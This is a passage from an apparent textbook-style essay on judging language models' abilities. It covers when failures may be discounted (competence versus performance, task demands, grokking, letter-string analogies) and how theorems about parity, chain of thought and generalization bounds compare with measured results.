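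Failure to predict does not prove an account wrong either. In the addition example, a correct account of the circuit would not help anyone predict errors caused by the sampler. An observer may also fail to work out what a correct explanation implies. A simulatability score therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation.

To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to intervene on it, preferably in a way that would expose a wrong explanation. Šekrst and Geld's example is a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital, Austin. When researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a replacement model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original computes with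 exactly these features. But the answer came from the original, and the swap would probably not have produced "Sacramento" if the graph had been badly wrong about how that model works.

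## When an account may set a measured result aside

In the addition example, a defender of the circuit could blame the 80 wrong answers on the sampler. This is *discounting*, which means keeping an account despite a contrary measured result by blaming the result on something else. The defender would be right if the correct sum had the highest logit every time. But discounting could protect any account from any result. Linguists and psychologists have long discounted failures by adults, infants and animals, and their experience helps show when it is justified.

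### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked", although it only repeats a construction that is easy to follow in shorter sentences. The usual explanation is that the speaker knows the grammar but runs out of working memory. Someone who speaks only English, however, can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they lack the competence.

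*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how this distinction changed the study of infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. So psychologists used a test that requires only looking. Babies watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and they stared longer at the floating one. Apparently they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

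Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns of meaningless noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". These labels don't by themselves show that the networks' vision is unlike human vision, because a network has to pick from a fixed list with no option such as "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

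The meaning of competence is less clear for a language model, since many people deny that language models know anything. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) therefore defines performance and competence without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In this sense, a pocket calculator with a broken display has the competence to add, whether or not it has a mind.

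Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom its failures. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, and they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause a failure: extra demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference from another mechanism.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

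Suppose you want to know whether a language model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". You could ask it which sentence is better English and have it reply with 1 or 2, or you could compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The first method requires the model to interpret the instruction and connect those probabilities to the digits 1 and 2, while the second doesn't.

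Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They asked each question twice, with the sentences in both orders, so that a habit of answering "1" would not help. The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance (50%) when asked, so someone who had only asked them would have concluded that they couldn't tell good English from bad.

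Hu and Frank's main prediction was that extra demands would hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested it in four areas:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask for the most likely next word | Read the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
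| Analogies between digit patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right and the tempting answer | No significant effect |

The evidence for grammar only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and Hu and Frank used a single wording for each question. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on digit analogies and word prediction over the course of its training, and the less demanding tests showed both abilities earlier.

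A test isn't better just because models score higher on it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and every other listed answer 5% or less, it will pass the multiple-choice version but usually fail when it has to write its own answer. Which result to trust depends on what the test is for. Hu and Frank's case is strongest for word prediction, because training optimises the same probability that the direct test measures. They admit that they define task demands informally. Other researchers have found models that write good answers more reliably than they choose them, perhaps because the wrong options in that study were deliberately hard to rule out.

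Still, the results support the caution in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) that a model's bad answers to questions about grammar don't prove that it lacks the grammatical rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to stories about false beliefs, where a model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability. But if the gap keeps shrinking as models grow, this should be a weaker excuse for today's largest models than for the ones Hu and Frank tested.

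### A failure that remained

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, were already comparing probabilities when they found a failure. They gave sentences with one clause inside another to four sizes of GPT-2 and checked whether the singular or the plural verb was more probable. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and the models almost never got this wrong.

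Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the inner subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural, every model preferred the wrong verb, "hold", more than half the time. A model that had merely lost track of the sentence would be wrong only about half the time, so something was pushing the models towards the plural. The models stayed above chance on the outer verb, "are", even though it is further from its subject.

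People also find such sentences hard, but they had done better than the models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2023 reply in which Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the comparison was unequal, because the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen each sentence without context. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models he tested did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

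The examples may have done more than explain the task, since a model could learn from them that the verb should agree with a noun in a certain position. But success on more deeply nested sentences makes it less likely that the model relied on a trick tied to one sentence pattern. In any case, Lampinen's result undermines the claim that people handle these sentences better than language models do, but not the measurement. Without examples, GPT-2 does favour the wrong verb, and an account of how it processes ordinary text has to explain why.

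### Too little computation

Language models, like students, may fail to solve a problem in one go but succeed when they can write out their working. A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, and theorems show that this limits what it can work out. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use them in later computation, and its answers often improve substantially. Reasoning models get extra training to do this, and Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that letting a model write more before answering raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions.

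Writing out the steps gives a model more computation but also changes its task, since it now has to produce useful text. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues increased the computation without changing the task, using a model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the tester chooses before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone who wanted to put glow sticks into jars needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

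With only two options, a single switch is weak evidence, because a model that could not interpret the sentence at all might also reach the right answer by luck. Scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of repetitions, which is stronger evidence. It is therefore reasonable to attribute some of the failures at low settings to too little computation, but not a failure that persisted at every setting.

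### A circuit hidden behind memorised answers

Lampinen and Geiping's team changed the conditions and inferred a hidden ability from the better score. In one small network, researchers could see the mechanism itself while the score was still bad. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7.

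There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible problems. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training problem right but did badly on the test problems. Its accuracy on the test problems rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ to get the angle of their sum. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of roughly

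$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Each $\alpha_k$ is a positive weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network uses five *key frequencies*, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely separate some of the answers, but the five together separate them clearly. If all the weights were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2.

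Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. When they removed everything from the logits except the key frequencies, the network's *loss* fell by 70%. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer, so lower is better. When they instead removed the directions in the activations that carry the key frequencies to the output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. So the network's success depends on rotation, and whatever else remains in it slightly raises the loss.

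They then computed two more quantities for earlier stages of training. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, and it measures how well the rotation circuit would do by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training problems when only the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network can answer those problems without the circuit.

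| Epochs | Loss on training problems | Loss on new problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first the network memorises, and removing the key frequencies does little harm because it isn't using them. Over the next 8,000 epochs the ordinary losses barely change. The excluded loss rises, however, which indicates that the network increasingly relies on rotation even for problems it had memorised, and the restricted loss shows that the circuit is beginning to work on its own. The sudden improvement comes last, as the network loses its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions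 with smaller weights.

Someone who claims that the network at epoch 9,000 contains a general mechanism for modular addition can answer the objection that the network fails on new problems. They can identify the mechanism, show that the network already uses it on the training problems, and remove the rest of the logits to see how well the mechanism does alone. These are better grounds than most people have when they set a bad score aside.

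The filter can't be supplying the answers by itself, because the loss stays high during the first 1,400 epochs even with the filter applied. Otherwise, one might suspect that the filter does the adding, since it keeps only waves that depend on $a + b$, much as flexible mappings found algorithms in random networks.

Interference explains only part of the failure, though. The restricted loss keeps falling after epoch 9,400, so the general circuit was still improving, whereas Millière and Rathkopf describe it as already formed when memorised answers get in its way. At any given epoch, the restricted loss is roughly the circuit's own shortfall, and only the additional loss on new problems is due to interference.

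The defender also relies on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, so at epoch 9,000 nobody would have known which frequencies to keep. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures are specific to this task and don't predict when the improvement will come.

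### When a success doesn't count

At epoch 1,400 the same network answers the training problems correctly, but this isn't evidence that it can add. The low excluded loss shows that it gets the answers without rotation, and memorised answers don't help with problems outside the training set. Researchers may set a success aside if it comes from a *shortcut*, a method that works on the test but not on everything the claim covers. The low excluded loss justifies discounting the early success, and its later rise helps justify discounting the failure.

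An unfamiliar method is not by itself a reason to dismiss a success. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake *mechanistic chauvinism*: treating any substantial difference from the way people do a task as a sign that the machine's solution isn't general. The rotation circuit is a counterexample. It adds hours by summing cosines, which hardly anyone does, but it works on thousands of problems that the network never saw in training.

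How general a method has to be depends on the claim. The circuit works only on a 113-hour clock, whereas a child who understands clocks could switch to a 12-hour one. So the network has a general method for its own clock, but nobody has shown that it understands modular arithmetic. A critic can reject the larger claim without chauvinism by naming inputs on which the network would behave differently from a system that understood modular arithmetic.

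Linguists also have to decide when to set a measured result aside. Millière (2024) writes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that people often assume language models capture only patterns of usage, not the competence underlying it, and that some therefore dismiss the models as irrelevant to linguistic theory. He thinks this is premature, because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its mechanisms. No result could count in a model's favour if every success were attributed to usage and every error to a lack of competence.

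### The dispute over letter strings

In one dispute, both sides discounted results. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models could match or surpass people on several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet.

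Critics suspected that the models were reciting familiar patterns from their training data. *Response* (2023) proposed checking this by repeating the test with a made-up alphabet, where a general ability to reason by analogy should work equally well. Lewis and Mitchell did something similar with the ordinary letters in a new order. For example, if the alphabet begins Q M D T R K S B and QMD changes to QMR, then TRK should change to TRB. The models did worse on such problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked that general ability.

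Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new problems also require counting. To get from K to B, a solver has to find K in an unfamiliar list and move two places along. Language models counted unreliably, but GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when it could write and run code to count. People have to count too, but Millière and Rathkopf think this may not hurt their performance, especially if they can look back at the printed alphabet.

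So Lewis and Mitchell discount the models' successes as a result of familiarity, while Webb, Holyoak and Lu attribute the failures to trouble with counting and set those aside instead. Both explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for each has gaps. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT models which letter comes just after or before a given one in the new alphabets, and the models mostly answered correctly. The models could therefore use the alphabets at least to some extent, and counting is a poor explanation for failures on problems that need only a single step, although the result doesn't show that the models can reliably take two steps.

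GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it can find the rule, because it has to work out "move two places" before writing a program that does it. But it could also write a program that tries many rules until one fits, in which case the search would replace some of the model's reasoning. A cleaner test would be to print each letter's position next to it in the prompt. This would remove most of the counting and leave the analogy, so if a model still failed, the failure would need a different explanation.

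### What a discount should require

These cases suggest three conditions for setting a result aside.

*There should be evidence of the interfering factor other than the result itself.* A model's failure isn't enough to show that it misunderstood the question. For the modular-addition network, the excluded loss on the training problems shows that the circuit is in use, regardless of the network's score on new problems. For the letter strings, researchers can test counting separately.

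*The result should change when the factor is removed.* Firestone gives an example where it didn't. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but their vocal tract may be unsuitable for speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, it became much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

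Firestone found a similar case among machines. Kim and colleagues tested nine image-recognition networks on whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and the networks had the same two possible answers as people, so neither the pictures nor the answer options could explain the networks' poor performance.

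The removal must not supply the missing ability. Researchers can check this by making the same removal in a system known to lack the ability, as with the restricted loss on the network at epoch 1,000. Retraining doesn't count as removal. Many image networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, and these networks classified by shape. The experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks already could.

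*The same rule should apply to successes and failures, and to people and machines.* If a few examples in the prompt are unfair help for a model, so is training for the human participants. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. One can check for a double standard by imagining the opposite result and asking whether the same excuse would still seem good enough.

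### Whether discounting makes an account unfalsifiable

One objection is that a defender can always find another excuse for setting a result aside. If the model fails with examples in the prompt, the defender can say they were the wrong examples. Similarly, astronomers who kept looking for the hypothetical planet Vulcan could have said that it was too small or too close to the Sun to see.

The second condition answers part of this objection, because every excuse becomes a prediction that the failure will disappear once the factor is gone. When it doesn't, the account loses support. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has some ability and that it doesn't. We remove one suspected factor, in a test that would reveal the ability 70% of the time if it exists and would wrongly suggest it 5% of the time if it doesn't. If three such tests, each independent of the others, find nothing,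 then

$$P(\text{ability}) = \frac{0.3^3}{0.3^3 + 0.95^3} \approx 0.03$$

A fourth excuse is still logically possible, but there is little reason to believe it. In practice, nobody knows these percentages, and tests of the same model are seldom independent, so confidence should really fall more slowly. A poor test is little use to either side. If each test would reveal the ability only 10% of the time, three failures would, by the same calculation, leave a 46% probability that the model has it.

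An account becomes unfalsifiable if nobody specifies the "ideal conditions" in Millière and Rathkopf's definition, so its defenders should name them before the test. For example, a test could disprove the claim that a model can solve certain analogies if the prompt numbers the letters.

### When the factor is part of the ability

Another objection is that the factor blamed for a failure may be part of the ability being tested. Someone who can solve an equation only when another person keeps track of the signs arguably can't solve equations. Likewise, applying a rule twice in an unfamiliar alphabet may be part of reasoning flexibly by analogy.

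Millière and Rathkopf propose that a factor is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its success in normal circumstances. The criterion works well for the two networks that add. The memorised answers play no part in solving new problems, so the interference they cause is auxiliary. But if a circuit drops a carry, the fault is in the part that produces the right sums, so the circuit's defenders can't discount the errors.

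The criterion has an awkward consequence for letter strings. Suppose a model solves the ordinary problems by recalling which letters follow which, without counting. Counting is then an auxiliary factor, as Webb, Holyoak and Lu say, because it contributes nothing to the model's normal success. But it contributes nothing only because the model depends on a familiar alphabet, as Lewis and Mitchell suspected. Both sides could be right about the mechanism and still disagree about whether to call it analogical reasoning.

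Limits on computation raise the same problem, because with unlimited time, even trying every possible answer would solve many puzzles. A claim about ability should therefore include the amount of computation allowed.

What to include depends on the purpose of the claim. Someone studying how networks learn can say that the network at epoch 9,000 has a circuit for modular addition. But anyone who has to rely on its answers at that point should go by the test score, because the network still contains the memorised answers and will get most new problems wrong.

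## Mathematical theories that measured performance seemed to contradict

Someone defending an account against a bad score has to show that something interfered with the test. A theorem that seems to clash with a measurement is a different case, because no measurement can make a correctly proved theorem false. A theorem states that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so if an experiment shows that the conclusion is false of some network, at least one of the assumptions doesn't hold for that network. This is Duhem's argument, except that the theory itself can't be what is false.

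Often a theorem and a measurement do not conflict, because the theorem proves less than people thought. If a theorem shows that some weights would solve a task, training can still fail to find them. A theorem that a network's error rate is at most 300% is true of every network, since no error rate can exceed 100%, and so it explains nothing about any of them. When theory and measurement seem to conflict, people may therefore have to drop an assumption, apply the theorem to fewer networks, or stop claiming that it explains what they measured.

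### Parity and the influence of one symbol

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state, easily learn to compute parity. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and almost all current language models, process all positions at once. Researchers who trained transformers on parity repeatedly found that the models learned it badly or failed on strings longer than those in training.

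An early explanation came from Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the $n$ positions of the input. If the scores behind these weights have a fixed maximum size, no position can get more than a constant divided by roughly $n$. A changed symbol therefore has an effect of order $1/n$ on what other positions receive. If every later step is smooth, meaning that a small change in its input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output, the effect is still of order $1/n$ at the end. For two strings $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one symbol before the last, the output logits satisfy

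$$|z(x) - z(x')| \le \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ depends on the weights but not on the length.

Changing any bit reverses the parity, so these two strings need opposite answers. If $c$ is 100 and the strings have 1,000 bits, their logits differ by at most 0.1. Even if the logits fall on the correct sides of zero, at least one is within 0.05 of it, so the network gives the right answer for that string a probability of at most about 51%. As strings get longer, that limit approaches 50%.

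This limits the model's confidence but doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, since always taking the more probable answer could still give the right one every time. Hahn did, however, prove that accuracy must fail for a simplified transformer whose heads each attend to a single position. He points out that an equally strong result for ordinary attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He also notes that his results concern sufficiently long inputs and need not limit practical systems, since for any maximum length there is a transformer that handles every shorter string perfectly.

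Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a transformer that computes parity at every length, choosing its weights by hand. A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions and so obtains $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. The MLP at each position $i$ compares $i$ with $k$ and outputs $1/n$ if they are equal and 0 if they are not. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them reveals whether position $k$, and therefore the number $k$, is odd. For even $n$, the final logit is

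$$z = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh b}{n^2}$$

with $b$ for a positive constant. The sign is always right, and the network scored 100% in tests on lengths up to 1,000. But at length 1,000, with $b = 1$, the logit is only about 0.0000015 from zero. Hahn's bound holds for this network, and anyone who had inferred from it that transformers can't compute parity was wrong.

Chiang and Cholak also found a way to avoid the bound itself. Transformers normally include layer normalisation, which rescales a set of activations by dividing them by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, this turns the pair (0.0000015, −0.0000015) into (1, −1), however small the original numbers were. This step isn't smooth in Hahn's sense, so his assumption fails and a designer can make the network as confident as they like. In practice, programmers set $\epsilon$ to a small positive number to avoid dividing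 by zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.00001, the same pair becomes roughly (0.0005, −0.0005). Hahn's assumption then holds, and in Chiang and Cholak's tests the network's confidence fell as inputs got longer, as he had predicted.

### From what a network can compute to what it learns

None of this explained why training failed. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with as many layers and heads as their hand-built one, and none learned parity. In the hand-built network, slight changes to the single weight that computes $k/n$ made performance swing rapidly between good and bad. A training procedure that adjusts weights in small steps would have trouble finding such a solution.

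The $1/n$ bound also overpredicts difficulty, since it applies equally to reporting the *first* bit of a string, which transformers learn without much trouble. Chiang and Cholak did find a related weakness in this task. Networks trained on short strings made mistakes on strings of 1,000 bits because attention to the first position became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this. The same change raised the BLEU score of a translation system trained on short sentences and tested on long ones from 11.4 to 12.4, but it made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. So the bound led to a useful prediction about real text, although it had failed as an account of what transformers can compute.

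Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, moved the explanation from what transformers can express to what they easily learn. They start from *average sensitivity*, $s_n$, the average number of bits in a string of length $n$ that would change the answer if flipped. It is $n$ for parity and 1 for the first bit. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1s, it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. They then consider a network's *sharpness*, the average squared change in its output after a small random change to its weights. For a wide enough network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and for long inputs, they prove that approximately

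$$\text{sharpness} \ge \frac{s_n}{2n}$$

For the first bit and for majority, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as strings get longer, so the theorem puts no real constraint on them. For parity it stays at ½ (or 1 if the outputs are exactly −1 or 1). A change to the weights, however small, ruins the network's answers on parity once the strings are long enough. Transformers that compute parity exist, but the networks immediately around each one compute something else.

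Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness in transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that it rose steadily with length for parity. For the less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. The theory also implies that transformers should tend to learn insensitive functions when several functions fit the data. Networks trained on part of a random function's inputs did fill in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. These tests leave out the runs that never learned the task, which is reasonable for measuring solutions but gives little information about how often training finds one. The theorem describes the solutions and their surroundings, not the path that training takes. Hahn and Rofin proved it only for transformers in which every position can attend to every other,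 which excludes GPT-style models, where positions cannot attend to later ones.

Other researchers predict which tasks a transformer will still solve on inputs longer than those it trained on. One approach uses C-RASP, a small programming language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner will handle longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program, and that parity has none. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers in experiments tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have such programs and fail to on tasks that don't. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), a four-layer transformer stayed above 96% accuracy at two to three times the training length on majority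 tasks, but not on parity tasks.

A prediction of this sort can also guide a remedy. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used a related language to find ways to improve results on longer inputs, and reported the first strong results on longer parity inputs for transformers trained from scratch. The claim that transformers can't learn parity is therefore also too broad unless it specifies the form of the task.

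### What intermediate steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps, depending on how the number of steps grows with the input length $n$:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
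| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute in one reading |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The upper limits are meaningful only if certain classes of problem differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume slightly modified attention and layer normalisation.

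Transformers learn parity well when they write the running parity after each bit, which seems to fit this table. But as Hahn and Rofin note, the table doesn't imply that parity is hard *without* such steps, because fixed-depth circuits that can count can compute it. Sensitivity explains the difference better. Each written step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so no step is sensitive to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin measured low sharpness for networks that used such steps, even at lengths of around 300.

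A task that no fixed number of passes can solve gives a better test of the limits in the table. In *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a network reads a sequence of rotations of an object and must name which of 60 orientations the object ends in. The order of the rotations matters. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer that doesn't write out steps can do no better on long sequences than guessing, which is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers trained to write the orientation after each rotation answered correctly at every length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Among networks trained to answer without written steps, accuracy collapsed at 16 rotations with two layers and at 64 with four, but a network with eight layers still got 89% right at 64. These results agree with the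 theory, which implies that extra layers can only postpone the failure.

He and colleagues state that all their results are exactly what the theorems predict, but some have another explanation. They gave the task in words to open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Without written steps, the models scored at most 3%, even with only four rotations. They did just as badly on two easier versions that a single pass can in principle solve, so the theorem can't explain these failures. On one of the easier versions, the small networks without written steps also reached only 25% at length 128. The theorem allows 100%, but as with parity, that is only an upper limit on what a network learns, and training didn't find the solution.

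Hahn's original inequality still holds. Its smoothness assumption fails only for an idealised form of layer normalisation. A narrower claim about how hard parity is to learn in a single pass has replaced the broad claim that transformers can't do parity. The narrower claim is more useful to experimenters because it predicts how sharpness changes with length and which tasks will benefit from written steps.

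### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory tries to explain why a model that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones. Its classical answer is that a model from a limited set can't match many examples by luck. In the simplest version, with $m$ independent training examples and a finite set $H$ of possible models, the following holds for every model $h$ in $H$ at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

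$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A guarantee that covers every model in the set at once is an example of *uniform convergence*. For a network with 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each and 50,000 training images, the square root is about 19. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 1,900%, which theorists call a *vacuous* bound.

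More refined measures of a network's capacity might have given better numbers, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, then trained the same networks with every label replaced by a random one. One network got all the training pictures right in both cases, but it got nearly 90% of new pictures right after training on the true labels and only about 10%, which is chance, after training on the random ones.

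Any bound that depends only on the network's design, the training pictures and the training error has the same value for the true labels and the random labels, because none of these differ. To be true for the random labels, it must allow an error of 90% on new pictures, so it can't explain the error of about 10% with the true labels. The experiment refuted the idea that the network does well on new pictures because its design is unable to fit noise, though the bounds remain correct theorems. Weight decay and other standard techniques against overfitting didn't explain the result either, since the network still got about 86% of new pictures right without them.

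A bound can avoid this argument by using properties of the weights that training finds, such as their overall size, because these can differ between true and random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that this may not be enough. They found that several published bounds of this type got worse as the training set grew, although the actual error fell. They also constructed cases in which the whole approach has to fail.

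In one of these cases, a network learned to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on, with one sphere slightly larger than the other. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The trained network got nearly all the moved points wrong, yet its error on new random points was low, because in so many dimensions a new point is almost never close to a moved one.

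The moved points are just as likely a training set as the original ones. So for a typical trained network $h$ there is an ordinary-looking training set $S'$ for which

$$|\,\text{true error}(h) - \text{error of } h \text{ on } S'\,| \approx 1$$

Uniform convergence must also cover this combination of network and training set, so it can't guarantee an error much below 100%. This remains true even if the set of models contains only networks that training produces, all of which do well on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this failure for a related linear model.

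Nagarajan and Kolter had good reason to write that uniform convergence "may be unable" to explain generalization in deep learning. Their examples are artificial, and nobody has shown that networks trained on real pictures or text behave the same way. Their argument also does not rule out indirect uses of uniform convergence. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2020 that one can sometimes apply it to a simpler stand-in for the trained model and then bound the difference between the two.

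Another approach, *PAC-Bayes*, bounds the average error of many randomly altered copies of the trained network. If the network still works after such changes, its weights don't need to be specified precisely, which gives a tighter bound. Compression works for a similar reason, since a model with a short description belongs to a small set. Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2024 to get the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, though the bounds were far above the measured error.

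Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, apply PAC-Bayes to functions that are sums of $\omega$ parities of $D$ bits each. They hand-build a transformer for such a function and calculate its sharpness, which grows at most like $\omega D^3$. The resulting bound covers any trained network that fits the data and whose weights and sharpness are no greater than those of the hand-built one. They have to assume that training finds such a network, but in their experiments the trained networks' weights and sharpness were both about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built network's.

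For ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit strings, the bound becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 training examples if one of its terms is measured rather than proved. The fully mathematical version needs about two billion examples, by which point the learner could have seen all of the roughly one million possible strings.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, presents the field as a collection of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. It notes that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. The newer theories make predictions that researchers can check. A bound that captures the right cause should fall as the training set grows and rise when the labels are randomised. Lintilhac and Shaikh's theory also implies that functions built from larger parities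 need more data. Its bound for a parity of $T$ bits grows exponentially with $T$ when the network answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it writes out its steps, which connects the theory to the earlier explanation of parity.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. Some researchers have proposed that this ability, called *in-context learning*, is a kind of training that happens in the activations. The proposal rests on a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023).

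Suppose that the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$, and the model should predict the matching $y_q$. One could fit a line $y = wx$ by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. It changes $w$ a little in the direction that most reduces the error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$ and taking one step of size $\eta$ gives

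$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad w x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

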